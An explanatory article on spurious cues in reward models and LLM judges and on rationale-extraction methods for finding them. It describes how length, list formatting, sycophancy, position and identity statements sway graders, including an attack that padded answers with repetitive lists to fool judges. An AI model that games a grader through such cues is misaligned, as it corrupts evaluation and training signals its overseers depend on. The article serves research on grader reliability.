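# Removing spurious cues from LLM-based graders, and whether extracted rationales show what the graders rely on

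## What is a spurious cue in an automated grader, and what is a rationale?

An automated grader is a model that scores texts or ranks them against each other. Most graders today are large language models. They mark exam answers and essays. AI developers also use them to compare the outputs of other language models (the answering models), to evaluate and train those models.

A grader's score can depend on features that have nothing to do with quality. If two answers have the same content, the grader may give a higher mark to the one that is longer, uses bullet points or sounds more confident. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue, or a shortcut. They have tried to remove these cues from graders, and to make graders give a rationale for each score, which is either a set of words picked out of the graded text or an explanation that the grader writes. A rationale helps to find a spurious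 cue only if it reflects what the grader used, and often nobody has checked that it does.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as the better. Write y+ for the chosen answer and y− for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that y+ is the better answer, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

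L = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's until the chosen answer leads by a good margin. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this loss as the standard one.

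The formula has no term for why an answer was chosen, so any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones can lower the loss, whether or not it made the chosen answers better.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives material along with instructions for judging it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual forms of output: a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from several options. Many judges also give reasons. A well-known prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to give a short explanation, then a verdict for answer A, answer B or a tie, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Both could bias the judges in that study. Most tended to favour whichever answer came first, and all were vulnerable to an attack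 that padded numbered lists with repetition, although GPT-4 was much less vulnerable than the others.

### Three facts about a cue

Suppose the question is how many days February had in 1900. Answer A reads: "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." Answer B takes 150 words to explain why the calendar needs leap years, state that every fourth year is one, divide 1900 by 4 and conclude that the month had 29 days. Only A is correct. A reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.8, which corresponds to a 31 percent probability that A is the better answer.

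The length of B may be to blame, but "length bias" can mean that people who labelled the training pairs chose the longer answer more often than not, that padding A with empty sentences raises its score, or that extra words do not make an answer to this question better. The first is a fact about the data, the second about this one grader, and the third about the task. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the labels or moves the score without bearing on the quality being graded, so length is a spurious cue here only if the third is true, along with at least one of the first two.

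Length can correlate with the labels without affecting a grader's score. Labellers may have picked longer answers because those were more complete, and a reward model may have learned to track completeness, in which case padding A leaves its score at 1.0. An LLM judge that never saw those labels may still give a padded A a higher mark. Length can also go along with real quality. If the question had been how to change a tyre, the longer answer might contain a step that the shorter one lacks.

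Length may also have played no part, and the grader may just lack the rule about century years. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call that a judgment error and distinguish it from bias. They define a judge as biased when its verdicts shift systematically with irrelevant attributes or the surrounding context while the quality of the answers stays fixed. B's higher score alone is not enough to tell which occurred. To find out, one has to make a counterfactual edit, a rewrite that changes one feature and aims to leave the rest alone, and see whether the score changes.

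*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured labels, scores and human opinion separately for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The labels came from 2,500 pairs in the Skywork collection, a preference dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, annotators chose the list 65.5 percent of the time. That is enough to teach a reward model a shortcut. By simple arithmetic, a model with no information except which answer had the list could cut its average loss on such pairs by about 7 percent by adding 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list.

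They had a language model rewrite answers to amplify one feature, then rewrite the results to undo the change. They compared these two versions so that both would have traces of rewriting. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1 percent. They used the majority vote of three people as a proxy for quality, on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the people's.

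The average covers large differences between the cues. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15 percent for structure, because people liked the lists too. List formatting was therefore the least spurious of the five cues by human vote, even though it strongly affected the scores. Whether it is a legitimate reason for a higher score depends on how much one trusts the vote, since people can also be biased toward neat formatting.

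A cue's effect on scores also depends on the grader. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three LLM judges favoured answers that the experimenters had merely expanded (+0.24 to +0.44 on the study's scale), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). When the experimenters instead truncated an answer, so that the longer version was more complete, every judge picked the longer one in at least 88 percent of cases. Subtracting points for length would help the first three judges on the expanded pairs, make Claude worse, and risk harming every judge on the truncated pairs.

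### Which cues move current judges

Zhou and colleagues sorted twelve cues into four categories for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs of answers in which human annotators had marked the better one, then added a cue that worked against it.

| Category | Cues | How the benchmark plants them |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertive tone, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete detail | A model rewrites both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one |
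| Context | Majority opinion, apparent reflection | The prompt reports that most people favour the worse answer, or a remark about thinking again comes between the two answers |
| Presentation | Position | The worse answer comes first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better answer opens with a statement of the writer's identity |

Labels that name the source or date of an answer are further context cues, outside the twelve.

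The benchmark's main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. Among the prompted LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate at 10.2 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo the highest at 35.2 percent. Judges with similar overall rates can have different weaknesses. o4-mini's overall rate was 12.3 percent, but the length cue alone made 30.5 percent of its correct verdicts wrong, compared with 11.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reward models score each answer separately, so the context and position tests do not apply to them. The best two had a rate of 11.4 percent on the remaining cues. Another, built on Tulu 3, got 55 percent of its originally correct choices wrong when the better answer opened with a statement of race.

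These rates depend on the assumption that the edits did not change which answer was better. For the rewritten answers and the identity statements, the team enforced this by discarding every pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. Gemini is itself an LLM judge here, so if it shares a weakness with the judges being tested, the filter may have removed the pairs that would have revealed that weakness.

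### Extracted and written rationales

An extracted rationale is a subset of the input's words, selected as the basis of a prediction. For answer B's high score, it might consist of the phrases "every fourth year" and "29 days". A written rationale is a statement that the judge generates before or after its verdict, such as "B explains the leap-year rule more accurately".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible rationales from faithful ones. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The sentence about B will convince a reader who does not know the century rule. But if removing the padding from B reverses the verdict, the grader relied at least partly on B's length, which the sentence leaves out. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. An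 extracted rationale made up of "furthermore", "in addition" and "it is worth noting" looks like a malfunction, but it may accurately reflect a grader that rewards connectives.

They illustrate the harm with a court that sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the court would trust it when it shouldn't. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. The tests should not rely on correct labels either, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

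Showing that people work better with a model's explanations does not establish that the explanations reflect its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have no connection with the model's reasoning.

### Two deletion tests

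The usual tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, set out two of them. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r now stand for the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

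Suppose a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.90. Removing the rationale words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. A high value indicates that the words mattered. With only the rationale words, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A low value is better here because it means the words are nearly enough to support the prediction on their own. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred answer can replace m.

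On the benchmark's film reviews, the more plausible of two word rankings was the less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each review by a classifier's attention weights, and again with LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outcomes. The attention ranking agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for the attention ranking's top words. Deleting words at random lowered it by 0.058.

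Neither test isolates the influence of the rationale. Deletion often leaves an ungrammatical fragment unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to that strangeness. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) also argue in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that sufficiency measures the influence of the words left out. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier is more confident on "the greatest family-oriented" than on the whole sentence, which makes sufficiency negative. The human-marked words were the same for every model they tested, but the scores differed. Without the context, BERT tended to lose confidence and ModernBERT tended to gain it.

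An extracted rationale cannot point to length as a cue, because length is not located in any particular word. If a grader adds points for length, deleting any twenty words will lower the score, so the twenty words in the rationale will look influential whichever they are. Comparing that drop in score with the drop from deleting twenty random words guards against this mistake, but it does not reveal that length was the cause.

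### Faithful to what?

Both formulas contain a model m, and their results hold only for that model. A rationale often comes from one model when the reader wants to know about another, so a claim that a rationale is faithful needs to specify which model it is faithful to.

In a rationale model, a generator selects words from a text and a predictor scores the text from those words alone. If researchers train such a model on human preference labels and it selects list markers, the most immediate claim is that the list markers explain the score of the model's own predictor, which received nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction, assuming that the two modules are independent, and did not run the deletion tests on them. Jacovi and Goldberg object to all arguments of this type, saying that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any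 other.

The list markers may also explain the labels, in that annotators tended to choose answers with lists. This claim about the data can be true even if no grader in use responds to lists.

Users usually want an explanation of a separate grader, such as a reward model that a company already trains with. The rationale model may never have been given any of that grader's scores. At a minimum, it needs high fidelity, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's term for the rate at which an explaining model reproduces the decisions of the model it is supposed to explain. Even perfect fidelity supports the explanation only if we also assume that two models with the same outputs reach them in the same way. For example, a predictor that checks for missing steps and a reward model that counts words will agree on every pair in which the more complete answer is also the longer one.

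## How does a generator-predictor model extract the words behind a score?

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the generator-predictor design, in which the generator selects words from a text and the predictor receives only those words. Both are neural networks, and the paper calls the predictor the "encoder". The training data contain texts and labels but no marked rationales, so the generator has to learn which words to select based on how well the predictor does with them.

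"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tests the method on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where users describe a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste. One reviewer gave five stars for appearance and mentioned "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A model that predicts the appearance rating should select that phrase and leave out the remarks about the smell of caramel.

### From text to mask to prediction

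Write the text as X, a sequence of L words, each represented by a vector of numbers. The generator computes a probability of selection for every word. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask M, a sequence of ones and zeros. The rationale is the product of the two:

Z = M ⊙ X = (M₁X₁, M₂X₂, …, M_L X_L)

A selected word keeps its vector, and every other word becomes a row of zeros. The predictor makes a prediction from Z, and the loss compares it with the label Y. Lei and colleagues used squared error because their labels were ratings. Later work on classification mostly uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label.

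Both networks train on this one loss. The predictor learns to make better use of the words it receives, and the generator learns to supply words that the predictor can use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still describes the method this way ten years later.

### Why the loss favours informative words

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, write the aim as maximising the mutual information between the label and the rationale:

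I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before one reads the review. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the rationale. If half of all reviews are positive, H(Y) is 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the selected phrases always leave one label with a probability of 90 percent, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.37. Phrases that are equally common in positive and negative reviews have zero mutual information with the label.

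The selection cannot change H(Y), which depends only on the labels, so maximising I(Y; Z) means minimising H(Y | Z). Nobody can compute that quantity directly for long texts, but the predictor's average loss gives an upper bound on it:

average cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + the predictor's average error in its probabilities

The error term (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero when the predictor assigns every label its true probability given Z. Training the predictor shrinks this term, while training the generator changes Z to lower H(Y | Z). Choosing Z to minimize H(Y | Z) is called the maximum mutual information criterion. Under this criterion, the generator can select any words that predict the label, including a spurious cue.

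### Penalties for long and broken selections

With nothing but the prediction loss, the generator could simply select everything, since no part of a text has more information about the label than the whole. Lei and colleagues therefore added one penalty for the number of selected words and another for the number of places where a selection starts or stops. Liu and colleagues use a common later version, which sets a target share s:

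Ω(M) = λ₁ · | (number of selected words) / L − s | + λ₂ · Σ |M_t − M_{t−1}|

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. The sum in the second term is 2 for three neighbouring words in the middle of a text and 6 for three words that stand apart, so it favours phrases over scattered words. The first term also penalises a selection that is too short. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) changed this term in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* to penalise only words above the target.

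### Getting a gradient through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. A mask of ones and zeros makes this difficult because a small change that raises a word's probability of selection from 0.60 to 0.61 will usually leave the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would give a smooth function, but a beer review of average length, about 145 words, has more than 10⁴³ possible masks, too many to evaluate.

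Lei and colleagues used a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning known as REINFORCE. Let the cost of a mask be its prediction loss plus its penalties. Then

gradient of the expected cost = expected value of [ cost(M) × gradient of log p(M | X) ]

where p(M | X) is the probability that the generator gives to the mask M. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the mask, so it is enough to sample a few masks, compute what each one costs and average the results. Every update lowers the probability of the sampled masks in proportion to their cost, and cheap masks gain because expensive ones lose more. The estimate is right on average, but with few samples it is noisy, and training can be unstable.

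Gumbel-softmax separates the random draw from the generator's weights. Suppose the generator gives a word a score of 0.4, which corresponds to a 0.60 probability of selection. The program draws a random number, say 0.2, from a fixed distribution, adds it to the score, divides the sum by a "temperature" of 0.5 and passes the result through σ. The mask value is σ(1.2) = 0.77. Because the random number does not depend on the generator, the mask value has a usable derivative with respect to the score: it rises at a rate of 0.36 per unit of score. Lower temperatures push mask values closer to 0 or 1.

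If the mask only scales an unwanted word down to 0.05, the predictor can scale it up again. A straight-through estimate prevents this by rounding each mask value to 0 or 1 when the predictor computes its output, so 0.05 becomes 0 and 0.77 becomes 1. It then updates the generator using the derivative of the unrounded value. This makes the gradient somewhat wrong, but the predictor receives each word either in full or not at all. *Learn from A Rationalist* combines this method with Gumbel-softmax.

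The method's main promise depends on that strictness. Liu and colleagues call this promise "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, however complicated the predictor is. If a rationale model scores an essay and the mask leaves out the headings, the predictor never receives their text. But the generator does receive it, and its choice of other words can pass on information about the headings.

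### Results on beer reviews

To test the selections, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which each sentence had a label for the aspect it describes. In the model for appearance, 96 percent of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95 percent for smell and 80 percent for palate. A model that selected about as many words by ranking their attention weights reached 81, 88 and 65 percent. These percentages measure plausibility, meaning whether the model selected words where a person would look for them.

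The result also depended on how the data was prepared. Ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so praise for the smell helps to predict the rating for looks. Lei and colleagues warn that this can confuse the model, so for each aspect they kept only 80,000 to 90,000 of the roughly 1.5 million reviews, choosing those whose rating was hardest to predict from the other ratings. They could weaken this spurious cue before training because they already knew what it was.

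In a second experiment, which involved finding similar questions on the forum AskUbuntu, discarding most of the words did not hurt retrieval. A model that kept about 12 percent of the question text scored 54.6 on a retrieval measure where 100 is perfect, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. The titles alone scored 60.0, so the people who wrote them were still better than the model at picking out the essentials.

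### A pairwise grader as an illustration

The same design can be adapted to a grader that compares two answers. Here is an invented example. Two people have explained how to change a tyre, in 20 words each:

- Answer A: "Loosen nuts first, then jack up the car, swap the wheel, lower the car again and tighten the nuts firmly."
- Answer B: "Jack up the car, loosen the nuts, swap the wheel, put the nuts back on and lower the car down."

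Annotators preferred A, because the wheel may spin if one loosens the nuts with the car in the air. The generator masks both answers and leaves the question intact. It selects "Loosen nuts first" from A and "Jack up" from B. The predictor scores each answer from its selected words, giving 2.0 to A and 0.5 to B, and the Bradley-Terry loss is

−log σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.20

With a target share of 10 percent, the three words from A exceed the target by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the two words from B meet it exactly. Each selection has one break. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.01, the total is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.27.

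Dropping "first" would save the 0.05. But if the predictor then gave A only 1.0, because "Loosen nuts" fits both answers, the Bradley-Terry loss would rise to 0.47 and the total to 0.49. Keeping "first" therefore gives a lower total. Over many thousands of pairs, such trade-offs determine which words the generator selects.

Because the labels came from people, the selected words explain, at best, what people preferred. Liu and colleagues say that the method in general is meant to explain the connection between texts and labels, not the output of a specific model.

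A company that wants to understand its existing reward model could retrain the generator and predictor on the reward model's verdicts instead of the annotators' choices. If the reward model prefers B, B becomes the chosen answer, so the predictor learns to imitate the reward model, including its mistakes. The rationales would then consist of words that predict the reward model's verdicts, which is closer to what the company wants. But the loss uses only the reward model's verdicts, not its internal computation, so even a predictor that matches every verdict may reach them differently.

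### Training the modules separately

Jain and colleagues blamed many of the original method's problems on training both networks together. When they ran it with five random seeds on single sentences from film reviews, its F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. It also needed a long search for suitable penalty weights.

Their alternative, FRESH, divides the work into three steps:

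1. A support model learns to classify full texts. Any method of ranking words, such as attention weights or gradients, then gives each word an importance score.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a yes or no for each word, for example by keeping the top 20 percent or the best continuous span of that length.
3. A new classifier learns to predict the labels from the extracts alone.

FRESH finishes its extracts before the last classifier starts training, so no gradient has to pass through the mask. On full-length film reviews, its best version reached an F1 of 0.94 with 30 percent of the words, against 0.95 for a classifier with the full text and 0.87 for the method of Lei and colleagues. On the single sentences, it kept a fifth of the words, which is only three or four words of a 17-word sentence, and reached 0.81, against 0.90 for full text and 0.74 for Lei and colleagues' method. The comparison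 may be somewhat unfair to their method, which tended to select everything or nothing until Jain and colleagues forced it to a fixed length at test time.

People also classified texts using the extracts. For film reviews, they were right 92 percent of the time with continuous spans from FRESH and 84 percent of the time with random spans of the same length. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the figures were 69 and 65 percent. The extracts were usable, but on these tasks not much more so than random spans.

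Jain and colleagues point out that the extract faithfully explains the final classifier even if the importance scores in the first step are not faithful to the support model. This guarantee is less useful for investigating a grader, because it would cover only the new classifier even if an existing reward model served as the support model. They also note that, even for the new classifier, the extract does not explain how it used the words or why the extractor chose them.

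### Selecting and classifying in one model

In *You Only Forward Once*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) argue that requiring a model to predict from the rationale alone is too strict, and that a rationale should only have to support the prediction. Their model drops words layer by layer as it processes a text, and predicts from a special position that it never drops. In the early layers, that position takes in information from all the words, so the model cannot guarantee that dropped words have no effect on the prediction.

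Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, accept the same trade-off. They train one transformer (the type of network behind current language models) as an ordinary classifier on the unaltered text. In the same pass, the transformer also produces a separate mask for each class, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, so a scientific abstract that addresses two hypotheses can have a different rationale for each.

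*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) trains the masks by running the model again on two altered copies of the text. The first copy keeps the words that the mask marks and blends the rest towards an uninformative filler vector. The second blends the marked words towards the filler and keeps the rest. The loss is low if the model recognises the correct class in the first copy and gives it a low probability in the second. The second copy replaces the complement predictor, a third module in some earlier models that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. The paper explains that training the generator to make that module fail forces all the relevant information into the rationale.

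Because the mask values vary smoothly, the masks can be trained with ordinary gradients. Brinner and Zarrieß do not train the classifier to do better on the altered copies, but training the masks can still change the classifier because the two share most of one network.

They also replaced the penalty for breaks, because raising its weight soon led to masks that selected all of the words or none. In their model, each word has a strength w and a reach r. It contributes w · exp(−d²/r) to the mask of a word d places away, and σ turns the sum of all contributions into a mask value. Training pushes r towards 3. At that value, a word contributes 72 percent of its strength to each adjacent word and 26 percent to each word two places away. This produces long spans without a separate penalty for breaks.

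The table gives their results on film reviews. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages over cut-offs from 5 to 95 percent of the words. Shapley value sampling, the strongest competing method on the deletion tests, estimates each word's contribution to an ordinary classifier by trying many combinations of words.

| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement with human-marked words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
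|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 0.316 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| Generator and predictor | 0.930 | 0.516 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| The same with a complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.458 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | 0.442 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.975 | 0.567 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

Unlike the other rationale models, the single model did not lose accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead over the ordinary classifier to variation between training runs. On their second dataset, 954 abstracts from invasion biology, it again had the best comprehensiveness (0.697), but its sufficiency (0.088) was worse than the generator-predictor model's (−0.052).

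The original design does worse than random words on comprehensiveness, which measures whether the predictor could have made the same prediction without the selected words. This is compatible with the method's faithfulness guarantee, which is that the predictor used only the selected words. A long film review states its verdict many times, so the remaining words may well be enough.

The single model's high comprehensiveness should also count for less, because its training rewards selecting words whose removal lowers the probability of the correct class, and the test measures almost the same thing. Its agreement with human-marked words also depended partly on human annotations. The model never trained on marked words, but Brinner and Zarrieß used agreement with such words on a validation set to decide which training checkpoint to keep.

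Because the classifier reads the whole text, its masks are faithful only as far as tests like these can show.

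## How can rationale extraction find a spurious cue and leave it out?

The maximum mutual information criterion rewards the generator equally for selecting real evidence or a spurious cue that predicts the label just as well. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) construct a small example of such a tie and break it by also using which part of the data each text came from.

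### A three-way tie

Suppose a beer review contains three remarks, each favourable (1) or unfavourable (0). The label Y is the reviewer's rating of the smell, good or bad.

- X1 is the remark about the smell. It causes the rating, and the two agree 90 percent of the time.
- X2 is the overall verdict. The rating influences it, and again the two agree 90 percent of the time.
- X3 is the remark about the palate. It has no direct connection with the rating, but it matches X1 and X2 when they agree, and is a coin flip when they differ.

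If half of the smell remarks are favourable, each of the three remarks predicts the rating with a probability of 0.9. Among reviews with a good rating, X1 and X2 are both favourable in 81 percent and differ in 18 percent. X3 is favourable whenever both are and in half of the cases where they differ, so it is favourable in 81 + 9 = 90 percent. A generator that may select only one remark therefore predicts the rating equally well with any of them.

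Now take a second group of reviews, perhaps of a better brand, in which 60 percent of the smell remarks are favourable. Nothing else changes. X1 still predicts the rating with a probability of 0.9, because reviewers still turn smell remarks into ratings in the same way. But good ratings are now more common:

P(Y=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

By Bayes' rule, this changes what a favourable overall verdict implies about the rating:

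P(Y=1 | X2=1) = (0.9 × 0.58) / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42) = 0.522 / 0.564 ≈ 0.926

The same calculation gives about 0.912 for X3. Each group of reviews is an environment, a subset of the data in which a spurious cue relates to the label differently than in other subsets. Only X1 relates to the label the same way in both environments.

### A second predictor that knows the environment

Chang and colleagues add this stability to the criterion as a constraint. The generator should maximise I(Y; Z) subject to

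Y ⊥ E | Z, or equivalently H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

where E is the environment and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once one has read the rationale, learning which environment the text came from should not help to predict the label.

To enforce the constraint, they train two predictors on the same rationale. One receives only the rationale, and the other also receives the environment. If their average losses are L_i and L_e, the generator minimises

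L_i + λ · (L_i − L_e)

plus the usual penalties for long and broken selections. The generator therefore cooperates with the first predictor and competes with the second, because it loses whenever the second can profit from knowing the environment. The second predictor is needed only in training, so a new text does not have to come with an environment label.

The next table works this out for the example, with equal numbers of reviews from both environments and λ = 10.

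| Selected remark | P(Y=1) if favourable, environment 1 | P(Y=1) if favourable, environment 2 | L_i | L_e | Generator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, smell | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.3251 | 0.3251 | 0.325 |
| X2, overall verdict | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.3239 | 0.3228 | 0.336 |
| X3, palate | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.3248 | 0.3245 | 0.328 |

On the mixed data, the basic criterion would pick the overall verdict, which has the lowest L_i. The penalty reverses the order if λ is greater than about 1. But the gap it acts on is only about 0.001 for X2 and even smaller for X3. When the environments are this similar, random variation in a small dataset could easily hide the gap.

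Chang and colleagues also prove that, in this causal structure, selecting X1 gives the lowest worst-case loss when an adversary chooses the test environment. The proof assumes enough data and predictors flexible enough to learn any distribution.

### Planted punctuation and correlated ratings

The experiments in *Invariant Rationalization* used small recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text word by word. In the first, Chang and colleagues planted a cue in film reviews by putting a comma or a full stop in front of every sentence. One mark went with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. This pairing held 90 percent of the time in one training environment and 70 percent in the other, but only 10 or 30 percent of the time in the test reviews, so a model that relied on the marks would usually be wrong on the test.

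The basic method selected the planted punctuation in 78.24 percent of the test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.25 percent. The invariant method never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.05 percent. The invariant method clearly succeeded, but the conditions were favourable. The cue differed in strength between the environments, as the method requires, and Chang and colleagues tuned both methods on validation reviews in which the punctuation had no relation to the label.

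The second experiment used the beer reviews. Lei and colleagues had discarded most of them to weaken the correlation between the ratings for different aspects. Chang and colleagues instead trained on reviews in which the rating for one aspect was easy to predict from the others. They split these by how easy the prediction was into two environments of 5,000 reviews each. They required every method to select a single run of 10, 20 or 30 words and compared the selection with human annotations. F1 measures the overlap, with 100 as a perfect match.

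For appearance at 20 words, the basic method had an F1 of 12.31 and the invariant method 53.48. Accuracy would not have revealed this difference. A third method, which used a complement predictor, had the best validation accuracy of the three (82.56 percent, against 81.30 for the invariant method), but its F1 was only 14.47 because it predicted the appearance rating from remarks about something else.

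Other results were weaker. For palate at 10 words, the invariant method had an F1 of 24.86, against 21.40 for the basic method. For aroma at 10 words, the method with the complement predictor was slightly ahead, at 32.57 against 32.36.

Chang and colleagues say their approach can rule out unwanted features without anyone knowing the pattern beforehand. The beer experiment does not quite support this, because they used the ratings of the other aspects to create the environments. They suggest beer brand as a more natural choice, but did not use it.

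### Environments for a grader

For a grader, the environments could be subject areas, the models that wrote the answers, or pools of annotators. Suppose some answers in a preference dataset open with "Great question!" When only one answer in a pair has this opening, annotators choose it 70 percent of the time on cooking questions and half of the time on programming questions. A predictor that receives the subject as input can use the phrase for cooking and ignore it for programming. Its loss is then lower than that of the predictor without the subject, so the training objective penalizes the generator for selecting the phrase.

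If annotators chose that answer 70 percent of the time in every subject, knowing the subject would not help, so the gap would be zero and rationale extraction would keep the phrase as if it were real evidence. It would also keep list markers in the Skywork data if annotators favoured lists equally often in every subject.

A constant effect is quite likely when annotators respond to the cue itself. In the beer example, the method keeps X1 because X1 causes the label. If annotators choose lists because lists look tidy, the list markers also cause the label, even though they do not make the answer better. So the method can remove features that merely accompany the annotators' reasons, but it cannot detect a bad reason that the annotators shared. Detecting one requires a measure of quality that is separate from the labels.

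The method can also penalise good evidence, because it assumes that real evidence has the same relation to the label in every environment. Factual errors break this assumption if one pool of annotators marks them down more severely than another. A similar problem arises when the environments are subject areas, since citing a source may improve a history answer but be irrelevant in a recipe.

### How many environments are enough?

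Chang and colleagues adapted the idea of environments from invariant risk minimization, a training objective that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. The objective is meant to produce a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the objective can fail even with unlimited data from each environment.

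Their model has invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. However, several unstable cues can add up to a stable one. A cue's strength here is how far its average value shifts with the label, with equal noise everywhere. Suppose an enthusiastic opening has a strength of 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while a bulleted list has a strength of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both. A third environment, in which each cue has a strength of 1, would show that the sum is unstable too, because its strength would drop to 2.

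Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the objective's best solution is the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses the environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the right one, so better optimisation leads to the wrong predictor. Texts have many features that could act as cues, and a preference dataset may have only a handful of subject areas to use as environments.

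A generator that can only keep or drop words cannot add two cues together directly. If it selected both the opening and the list, the second predictor would still predict better by knowing the environment, because it could weigh the two cues differently in each one. But the generator reads the whole text before selecting words, so in principle it could keep the list markers only when the enthusiastic opening is also present, and its selection would then carry a mixture of the two cues. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not analyse rationale extraction, so how often this would happen is an open question.

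Their result for non-linear models is more negative. They construct a predictor that matches the right one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. In a test environment sufficiently different from the training environments, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained model. If the cues also reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the penalty alone would not rule it out, but not that training would find it.

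*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) finds that invariant risk minimization can fail on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated it. Its practical form can miss natural invariances and then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. It is also extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

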